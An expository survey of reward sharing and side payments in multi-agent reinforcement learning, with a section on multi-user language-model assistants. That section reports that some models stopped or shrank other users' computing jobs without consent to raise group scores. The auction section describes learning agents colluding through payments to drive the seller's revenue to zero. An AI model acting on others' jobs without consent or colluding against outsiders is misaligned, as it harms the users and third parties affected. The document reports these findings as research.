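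Apt and Schäfer also give a version of the measure that adds a share of the total to each agent's payoff, then scales the new payoffs down until their total matches the original. This version needs no extra reward, so it avoids the objection from Willis and colleagues that the measure leaves the source of the added reward unexplained. Each agent in effect keeps a share of (1 + α)/(1 + nα) of its own payoff, which is 2/3 in the running dilemma and k/n in the public goods game, exactly as under reward exchange.

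The measures differ when cooperation is already an equilibrium but is risky. Willis and colleagues use a Stag Hunt where both agents get 4 if they hunt and 1 if they forage. If only one hunts, it gets 0 and its partner gets 3. Mutual hunting is an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero and no sharing is needed. But an agent that expects its partner to forage still does better by foraging. The stricter measure requires hunting to be the better choice in that case too, so the agents must keep less than 2/3 of their reward. This measure is more useful for learners, which often settle on foraging.

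Exchanging rewards can't always protect an agent that cooperates alone. In Wang and colleagues' medium-risk Stag Hunt, an agent that hunts alone loses 7 and its foraging partner gains nothing, so sharing rewards gives the hunter nothing in return. Willis and colleagues exclude games like this from their definition of a social dilemma because cooperating can lower the group's total reward.

Apt and Schäfer also found an infinite selfishness level for their model of the tragedy of the commons. This can happen when agents can choose any amount of a resource to use. If an agent uses slightly more than it would in the best outcome, its gain is proportional to the extra amount, but the group's loss grows only with the square of that amount, so the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. Only a fully common reward would produce exactly the best outcome, although agents that keep more of their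 own reward may come very close.

### Estimating the level in simulated worlds

Nobody can list every course of behaviour available in Harvest or Clean Up, so the self-interest level has to come from experiments. The 2025 study by Willis and colleagues estimates it as follows:

1. Train one agent on its own, then gradually add others until the group is complete. Each agent keeps all its reward.
2. Lower s in nine stages, and train the same agents for another 9,000 episodes at each stage.
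3. Find the value of s that gives the highest average total reward. The estimate is the largest s at which the total is not significantly lower than this.

Willis and colleagues deliberately begin the exchange with agents that have learned to act selfishly. If these agents then learn to cooperate, cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky starting point.

In Harvest, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples while keeping all their reward, but groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. This fits the theory, since an agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. The table shows the average total reward with seven agents at the values of s nearest the estimates.

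| Share kept (s) | Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues estimate that the self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. With a common reward, each of the seven agents would keep only 0.14 of its own reward. An agent that keeps 0.25 values another agent's apple half as much as its own, the same weighting as in the mixture that worked best for Guo and colleagues in Clean Up. In Harvest, however, Guo and colleagues' agents did better with a common reward than with that mixture, so the best amount of sharing probably depends on the training method as well as the game.

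The estimates are fairly rough because they come from five training runs and a limited set of values for s. The difference between the two worlds also depends on the statistical threshold. In Clean Up, the total was lower at 0.29 than at 0.25, with a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 as significant. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would have been between 0.29 and 0.33, the same as for Harvest.

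Willis and colleagues also put agents that had only played alone straight into a full group. These agents learned to cooperate, though more slowly, even at a value of s slightly above the estimated range. Agents may therefore need to share less to prevent a selfish outcome than to get out of one that has already formed.

The highest total the agents learned to reach was also below the maximum possible. Seven cooperating agents in Harvest collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone. Under a common reward, all seven would have gained if one agent had harvested the whole map while the other six waited in a corner.

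### A cleaner with no apples

Before reward exchange, three agents in a recorded Clean Up episode cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when apples stopped growing. After training with exchange, one of these agents cleaned full time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

At s = 0.25, each agent receives one eighth of every other agent's reward. If six harvesters had picked equal numbers of the 4,613 apples, the cleaner would have received about 577 and each harvester about 673. Under a common reward, all seven would have received the same amount.

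Reward exchange works by giving the cleaner a fraction of each apple, so that it loses reward if it stops cleaning and fewer apples grow. An idle agent would receive the same fraction, so the cleaner's income is not compensation in the sense used here. The others don't have to notice who cleaned or decide what the work is worth.

### A world that was not a dilemma

Willis and colleagues tested their method in a third environment, Externality Mushrooms, where five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, divided equally among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. This looks like a social dilemma, because an agent gets 1 from eating a red mushroom and only 0.4 from eating a green one.

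Reward exchange did not improve performance, which fell slightly as agents shared more. Willis and colleagues then mixed agents that tended to eat the mushrooms benefiting everyone with agents trained to look after themselves. The group's total reward was highest with one selfish agent, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma, which requires that cooperating always benefit the group.

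Green mushrooms were also the better choice for a purely selfish agent. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when others eat the new growth. Agents that trained in a full group from the start almost always ate red mushrooms, because this benefit comes too late for them to connect it with their choice. Agents that first trained alone could learn to eat green ones more easily, because a green mushroom gives a lone agent the full reward of 2. Sharing reward may not help agents that haven't yet learned what is already in their own interest.

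### Why full sharing can do worse

Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard for agents to tell which of their actions earned anything, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose the rewards that seven agents earn vary independently and by similar amounts. With a common reward, an agent's own earnings account for only a seventh of the variation in its reward. If it keeps 25% of its own earnings, they account for 40%, so it can tell more easily whether its actions worked.

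The same difficulty can produce "lazy" agents, which rely on the others' work even though they would receive more by helping. Willis and colleagues suggest that letting agents keep more self-interest reduces both problems.

The evidence on how much self-interest agents can keep is mixed. In both Harvest and Clean Up, agents did best at the estimated self-interest level, but their totals at the next lower values of s were not significantly worse. Guo and colleagues also found opposite results in the two worlds.

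### Agents that learn how much to share

In the experiments so far, the researchers set the amount of sharing. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) instead lets each agent learn how to divide its own reward among itself and the others. The total reward stays the same, and every agent starts by keeping 99% of its own.

The method tries to lower the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the total loss in the worst equilibrium that self-interested agents might reach to the lowest possible total loss. In the running dilemma, the two agents lose a total of 4 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, so the price of anarchy is 2. Calculating it for a complex game is impractical, so Gemp and colleagues derive an estimate that each agent can make from its recent training. In the resulting procedure, an agent tries a slightly different division of its reward for a random period. If its results get worse,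 it adjusts its division in the opposite direction; otherwise, it leaves the division as it was.

In one test, four drivers chose routes through a small road network. Each trip took 65 minutes until a new shortcut opened. The shortcut was faster for each driver, whatever the others did, but when they all took it, congestion raised everyone's time to 80 minutes. Agents with D3C stayed close to the best possible average time even with the shortcut open. In the coin-collecting game, their total reward was close to that of agents trained on a common reward, although some pairs alternated between cooperation and defection.

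In Clean Up with five agents, D3C raised both the group's total reward and individual rewards compared with selfish learning. The agents took turns cleaning and harvesting, and each finished with a positive return from the game. With a common reward, two agents always became permanent cleaners while three picked the apples. The common reward still gave the highest total, so D3C's more even division of labour yielded somewhat fewer apples.

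In a two-agent game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pair of agents using D3C began almost entirely selfish and ended up giving both agents' losses equal weight. Less sharing might have been enough, since D3C does not look for the most self-interest that agents can keep.

Agents might also do better by leaving the arrangement. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that D3C conserves the total reward. They cite a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite to explain why no mechanism can always combine a conserved total with the best outcome, voluntary participation and self-interested behaviour.

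Suppose k is 1.6 in the seven-agent public goods game and every agent shares 85% of its reward. If one agent stops sharing and contributing, the other six still gain by contributing because they continue to share with one another. The agent that stopped keeps all its own reward and still receives part of theirs, which raises its payoff from 1.6 to about 3.5. With only two agents, each has less incentive to stop sharing, because the reward each agent shares is the other's only reason to cooperate.

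Agents can also reach an agreement through a market in reward shares. Willis and colleagues describe a proposal by Kyrill Schmid and colleagues in which agents trade rights to part of one another's future rewards. In the running dilemma, an agent that owned enough of its partner's reward would benefit from cooperating, just as under reward exchange.

Traders have to agree on a price, which is difficult because a share in B's reward is worth more if A will cooperate, and whether A cooperates depends on how large a share A owns. Willis and colleagues avoid this problem by having agents give reward away instead of buying it, though the agents must then agree on how much each will give.

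### One assistant each, or one for everyone

Language-model assistants raise a similar question when several people use a shared resource. Each person can have a separate agent, or one agent can weigh everyone's requests together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

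In their November 2026 summary, Paliskara and colleagues report worse group outcomes with separate agents in each of four environments. In the first, researchers share a limited budget for AI computing. In the second, programmers try to merge code changes before a deadline. The third simulates a fully booked clinic that must fit in urgent patients and rebook those they displace. The fourth involves group food orders, restaurant reservations and trips. The table gives the results for two models when the separate agents could message one another.

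| Environment | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen, other patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In tests on group orders and bookings, a single agent met one person's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as separate agents did.

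These gaps reflect both self-interest and limited information, because the single agent serves everyone's interests and also sees everyone's requests. The clinic results suggest that information matters a great deal. When patients gave the facts about their urgency over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93% of the time as a single agent and 57% as separate agents. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 97% and 93%.

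In group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late. It had been sent in at least 94% of the completed cases, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the failures, compared with 46% when they reran the same cases without the rule.

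Separate agents also left work to one another. In the computing environment, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a team leader improved results at every group size, even when the leader could only give advice. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Agents can therefore serve different people and still do well as a group if they have the right information and clear priorities.

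Agents can also improve group performance in ways that hurt individual users. In the computing environment, the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A language model judged whether there was consent. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

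## Who gains, who is exploited and who can refuse

A higher total payoff can come from an arrangement that is bad for one of the agents. When two LIO agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each learns to reward the other and both cooperate. Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, which can receive rewards but not give them. The LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Their total payoff settled near −3, which is better than the −4 of mutual defection, but only the ordinary learner was cooperating.

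### Who ends with what

Before payments, the LIO agent gets 0 and its partner gets −3. What each has afterward depends on the size of the payment and who bears its cost. A payment must be above 1 to work and can be at most 3. A LIO agent treats its own payments as free.

| Payment | Is it deducted from the payer? | LIO agent | Ordinary learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | No | 0 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
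| 1.1 | Yes | −1.1 | −1.9 | −3 |
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | −3 | 0 | −3 |

If the LIO agent pays 1.1, it takes most of the gain. If it pays 3 and the payment is deducted in full, it ends up with −3, which is worse than the −2 it would get if both agents defected. Nothing in its training prevents this. Yang and colleagues report the total for this pair but not the payment, so we know which agent did the work but can't tell which one gained more.

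Their one-sided version of the Escape Room, where only the LIO agent can leave, gives a clearer case. Its partner, an ordinary learner, can either pull the lever for −1 or stay put for 0. The partner learned to pull the lever, but its average reward was below 0 even with the LIO agent's incentives included, so it would have done better by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentive has to exceed 1 only early in training. Later the partner explores less, so it may keep pulling the lever even when the incentive no longer makes up for the −1. They leave open how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others.

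### When agents can reject a payment

In the master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) tested whether a right of refusal would reduce exploitation. The thesis measures exploitation as the amount by which an agent's return, including payments, is lower when other agents can pay it than when it is an independent learner.

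This measure depends on how well independent learners do. In the original Escape Room, they both went to the closed door and got −1, the same as an agent that pulls the lever without compensation. Such an agent would therefore not count as exploited, even though it could have got 0 by staying put. Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1, and independent learners then stayed put. Two LIO agents still cooperated in this version, but one took the reward while the other kept pulling the lever after the incentives had stopped.

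Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. A rejected payment doesn't reach the receiver, but the sender still bears its cost. Exploitation and collaboration both stopped, and both agents stayed at the start for a reward of 0.

This result doesn't show that a right to refuse rules out fair cooperation. The agent at the lever needs at least 1 to break even, and the agent at the door loses out if it gives more than 1.1, so fair compensation has to fall between 1 and 1.1. With the original prize, anything from 1 to 10 would do. The pair also lost very little when cooperation broke down, because the most they could have earned together was 0.1.

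Most rejections were probably random exploration, so the agents may not have been bargaining. A payment is never negative, so rejecting one can't raise the receiver's reward at that moment. Refusal helps only if it leads the sender to offer more in later episodes, and an ordinary learning algorithm doesn't credit an action for rewards in later episodes. If a receiver rejects half of its payments at random, even the largest payment LIO allows in this game, 2, is worth only 1 on average, which just offsets the penalty for pulling the lever. Charging the sender for rejected payments makes offers even less attractive.

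The result comes from one small game, and the thesis doesn't state the number of training runs. The result does show that refusal can protect an agent from a bad deal without getting it a better one. Chelărescu suggests giving the receiver the same kind of look-ahead LIO gives the payer, so the receiver could learn how its refusals change later offers. A simpler first test would be to restore the prize of 10 and refund rejected payments.

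In Clean Up, the thesis found the opposite problem, with the harvester paying so much that it ended on about −60 while the cleaner ended on about 100. Independent learners got about 5 each, so payments raised the pair's total from about 10 to about 40 but left the payer worse off. A right to reject payments does not protect the payer. Whenever the harvester tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. The harvester probably overspent because the thesis kept LIO's original settings, which barely penalize the incentive function for payments.

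The veto in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts is stronger, because an agent can refuse before any work begins, and the proposer then loses its gain too. But if the agent accepts, the proposer can still keep nearly all of the benefit.

### Two equilibria that favour different players

Even when nobody ends up worse off, the players may disagree about which arrangement they want. Kolumbus and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has unequal payoffs. If both players' agents defect, each player gets 1/3. If only one agent defects, its player gets 2 if that is player 1 but only 1 if it is player 2, and the other player gets 0. With payment policies, there are again two equilibria, one in which player 1 pays and one in which player 2 pays, and the payment for cooperating is just over 1/3.

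| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Player 1 pays | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Player 2 pays | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Player 2 prefers the equilibrium with half the total payoff, because there it makes the payment and keeps the gain. If player 1 paid about 0.7 or more instead of 0.33, player 2 would also prefer the better equilibrium, and player 1 would still have about 1.3. A self-interested player 1 has no reason to offer this, since 0.33 is enough to get the work done.

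### What is fair pay for a cleaner?

So far, the payer has usually covered what the worker gave up and little more. Such a payment can work without being fair. Suppose a cleaner and a harvester share a river. If the cleaner picks apples instead of cleaning, it earns 2 and the harvester earns 4. If it cleans, it earns nothing and the harvester earns 10. Cleaning raises the total from 6 to 10, and the harvester could pay for it in several ways.

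The smallest payment that covers the cleaner's cost is 2. At that payment, the cleaner has no reason to object, but the harvester keeps the entire gain. A payment of 5 would split the total equally, even though the harvester would have earned more than the cleaner without any agreement.

The *Coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, takes the players' alternatives into account. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) defines it by splitting a two-player game into two parts. If the players' payoffs are a and b, the first part is a team game in which both get (a + b)/2. The second is a contest in which the first player gets (a − b)/2 and the other loses the same amount. The first player receives half of the highest possible total plus what it can guarantee itself in the contest, and the second receives half of the total minus that amount.

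In the example, half the highest total is 5. In the contest, the cleaner scores (0 − 10)/2 = −5 by cleaning and (2 − 4)/2 = −1 by picking apples, so its best score is −1. The Coco value therefore gives the cleaner 5 − 1 = 4 and the harvester 5 + 1 = 6. Each gets 2 more than it would without the agreement.

Now suppose the cleaner could also pollute the river, which would leave the cleaner with 1 and the harvester with 0. The cleaner would never do this for the payoff alone, since picking apples earns it 2. But polluting scores (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 in the contest, which raises the cleaner's Coco value to 5.5.

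| How the harvester pays | Payment | Cleaner ends with | Harvester ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the cost | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Splits the total equally | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coco value | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Coco value if the cleaner can pollute | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

There are good arguments for the Coco value. Kalai and Kalai note that the major theories of bargaining and arbitration all give this answer for two players who can pay each other. It is also the only rule that meets five simple conditions, one of which is that giving a player another option must never lower that player's share. But that condition also lets a player profit from being able to do damage. This is plausible as a prediction of what two hard bargainers would agree on, but it seems wrong to me to call it a neutral standard of fair pay for cleaning, because the cleaner in the last row does the same work as the one above.

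*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), the longer paper by the same two economists, gives a case where the Coco value and an equal split agree. One player's only choice is whether to lose 1 so that the other gains 3. Under the Coco value, the other player pays 2 in return, which leaves each with 1. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coco value gives each agent −1 with no net payment, because their positions are identical.

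All of this requires binding agreements, a common unit of reward, and players who know how much reward each player loses by doing the work. Kalai and Kalai allow for private information, but only about facts that everyone can check after the game. A cleaner could exaggerate a loss that nobody else can ever observe, much as an agent could profit from false reports under DRIVE.

With more than two players, even the principle becomes ambiguous. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) extends the Coco value to games with many players and many steps. The extended value depends on how far each possible coalition could get ahead of everyone outside it. In the three-player Escape Room, each agent's value is 2.67, a third of the total of 8. The agent at the door therefore pays each of the two agents at the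 lever 3.67, although pulling it costs each of them only 1.

Chen and colleagues offer two versions of this calculation. One considers what coalitions could do to each other over the whole future, while the other looks one step ahead and relies on the players' values after that. The two always agree for two players but can differ for three. In a game where three agents cross a grid and one starts closer to its goal, that agent gets 162 under the first version and 186 under the second, out of the same total of about 286. Each version meets a reasonable condition that the other violates, so we can't settle mathematically which is fairer. The researchers calculated these payments from full knowledge of the game, and self-interested learners would still need a reason to make them.

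### Motives for equality

Instead of calculating fair payments, designers can make agents care about how rewards are divided. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from behavioural economics in which agent i, in a group of N, learns from

rᵢ − α × (total by which others are ahead of i) / (N − 1) − β × (total by which i is ahead of others) / (N − 1).

The weight α works like envy and β like guilt. Because agents pick apples at different times, they compare running totals of reward in which older rewards gradually count for less.

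Guilt worked best in Clean Up. A harvester with guilt loses some reward as soon as it gets ahead of the cleaners, so it doesn't have to learn from the apples that later fail to grow. This raised the group's total reward without fines, but only if enough of the agents had guilt. Envy did not increase cooperation in Clean Up. It worked best in Harvest, where envious agents fined those that over-picked, and one such agent in a group of five was enough to help. Guilt brought only a small improvement there, even when all five agents had it. Envy may have worked better in Harvest because a fine can more easily stop an agent from picking an apple than teach it to clean a river.

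An agent averse to inequality can prefer an outcome with a lower total reward. With Hughes and colleagues' envy weight of 5, an agent that gets −1 while its partner gets −0.5 values the outcome at −1 − 5 × 0.5 = −3.5. It would rather both got −2, although that is worse for each of them.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided. They expressed the division as an angle, based on the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. A target of 0° means all reward should go to the agent, 45° means equality, and 90° means all reward should go to the others. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between its target and the actual angle.

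The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the average total reward after training.

| Population | Harvest (separate patches) | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° (equality) | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
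| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents that aimed for equality earned almost nothing in Clean Up, so they had almost nothing to share. Altruists earned far more, but their rewards were less equal than those in most other populations, with a few agents getting most of the apples. This makes sense because an altruist comes closest to its target by earning nothing while others earn a lot, but some agents still have to pick the apples. McKee and colleagues note that in uniform populations some agents often take on the shared work permanently, whatever the rest of the group does. The full-time cleaner that appeared under reward exchange was in a similar position, though it received a share of the harvest.

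McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences help agents learn more general and successful behaviour. The totals are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the best mixed population averaged 75° and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare it with. Its agents may have done better than pure altruists in Clean Up because they kept some interest in their own reward, rather than because they differed from one another. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference. In a follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues found that mixed preferences produce varied behaviour in several other kinds of dilemma. Agents that learned to respond to this variety also coped better with unfamiliar partners in some situations.

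### When the bidders gain and the seller loses

Agents can also divide their gains fairly and still harm someone outside the group. Kolumbus and colleagues show this with repeated single-item auctions, in which learning agents bid on their owners' behalf. The owners can set payments between their agents, but the seller is not part of this arrangement and cannot refuse it.

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the stronger bidder and 6 to the weaker one. If both bid these amounts, the stronger bidder wins and pays 6.

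The stronger bidder's owner can avoid this by making two promises: its agent will pay the other agent a tiny amount whenever it bids 10 and the other bids zero, and an enormous amount if it ever bids anything but 10. The second promise makes 10 the only sensible bid for the stronger agent. The weaker agent can't profit by outbidding it, so it learns to bid zero and collect the tiny payment. The price falls to zero, and once the agents have learned, the stronger one never has to make the enormous payment.

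Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works for any number of bidders and any no-regret learners, as long as the two highest values differ. Making no payments is never an equilibrium among the owners. In one approximate equilibrium, where no owner could gain more than a tiny amount by changing policy, the bidders keep the full value of the item and the seller's long-run revenue is zero.

The results for *first-price auctions*, in which the winner pays its own bid, are more limited. They cover *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose an action that has so far done clearly worse than another. With any number of bidders using such agents, at least one owner gains by introducing payments. With two bidders, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both better off than they would be without payments, and the seller earns less revenue.

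The proof uses a policy in which the stronger bidder pays the weaker one a fixed amount for bidding zero. The best amount is half the item's value to the weaker bidder, or 3 in this example. Both bidders then vary their bids between 0 and 3, and the weaker one wins about 22% of the time. The table applies the formulas to the example.

| Values of 10 and 6 | Stronger bidder | Weaker bidder | Seller | Total |
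|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, price of 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Second-price, with payments | Almost 10 | Just above 0 | 0 | 10 |
| First-price, with a payment of 3 | 4.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |

In the first-price auction, the bidders' combined reward nearly doubles, from 4 to 7.9, but the total including the seller's reward falls by about 9% because the item sometimes goes to the bidder that values it less. In both auctions, a researcher who added up only the bidders' rewards would report a large success.

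The first row slightly overstates what the seller earns in the second-price case, since no-regret learners tend to bid below their true values there even without payments. The model also leaves out a minimum price, which would limit the seller's loss. Still, these outcomes require only that each owner look for a payment that raises its own profit; the bidders need no secret plan or shared goal.

### Free payments or limits?

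The case for letting agents pay each other freely is that payments can get work done that nobody would otherwise do. Payments need no central authority, and with two players they leave neither owner worse off in equilibrium. A ban would stop a harvester from paying a cleaner as well as one bidder from paying another, and it would be hard to maintain because owners often gain by paying.

The first reason to limit payments between agents is that they affect people who have no say in them. Kolumbus and colleagues note that competition law restricts payments between rival firms, but a learning agent with access to money might pay a rival whenever this improved its objective. It is not yet clear how regulators should define such conduct or whom they should hold responsible. Agents may also pay each other outside the platform that runs the auction, where the seller can't see the payments.

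A payment can buy an action that raises the total or one that only moves money between parties. The cleaner gives up apples so that more will grow, which raises the total from 6 to 10, so the harvester can cover the cleaner's loss and still gain. In the second-price auction, the weaker bidder gives up nothing by bidding zero, since it would have lost anyway, and its bid only moves money from the seller to the winner. If the bidders had to make up the seller's loss, they would have no gain left to share, and in the first-price auction they would be worse off than when they started.

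This suggests allowing payments when those who gain could compensate everyone who loses, and requiring the gainers to actually compensate the losers when the losers had no chance to refuse. To apply that rule, someone would have to observe the payments and estimate what would have happened without them. Both are easy in a two-player game with known payoffs and much harder in a market with thousands of auctions an hour.
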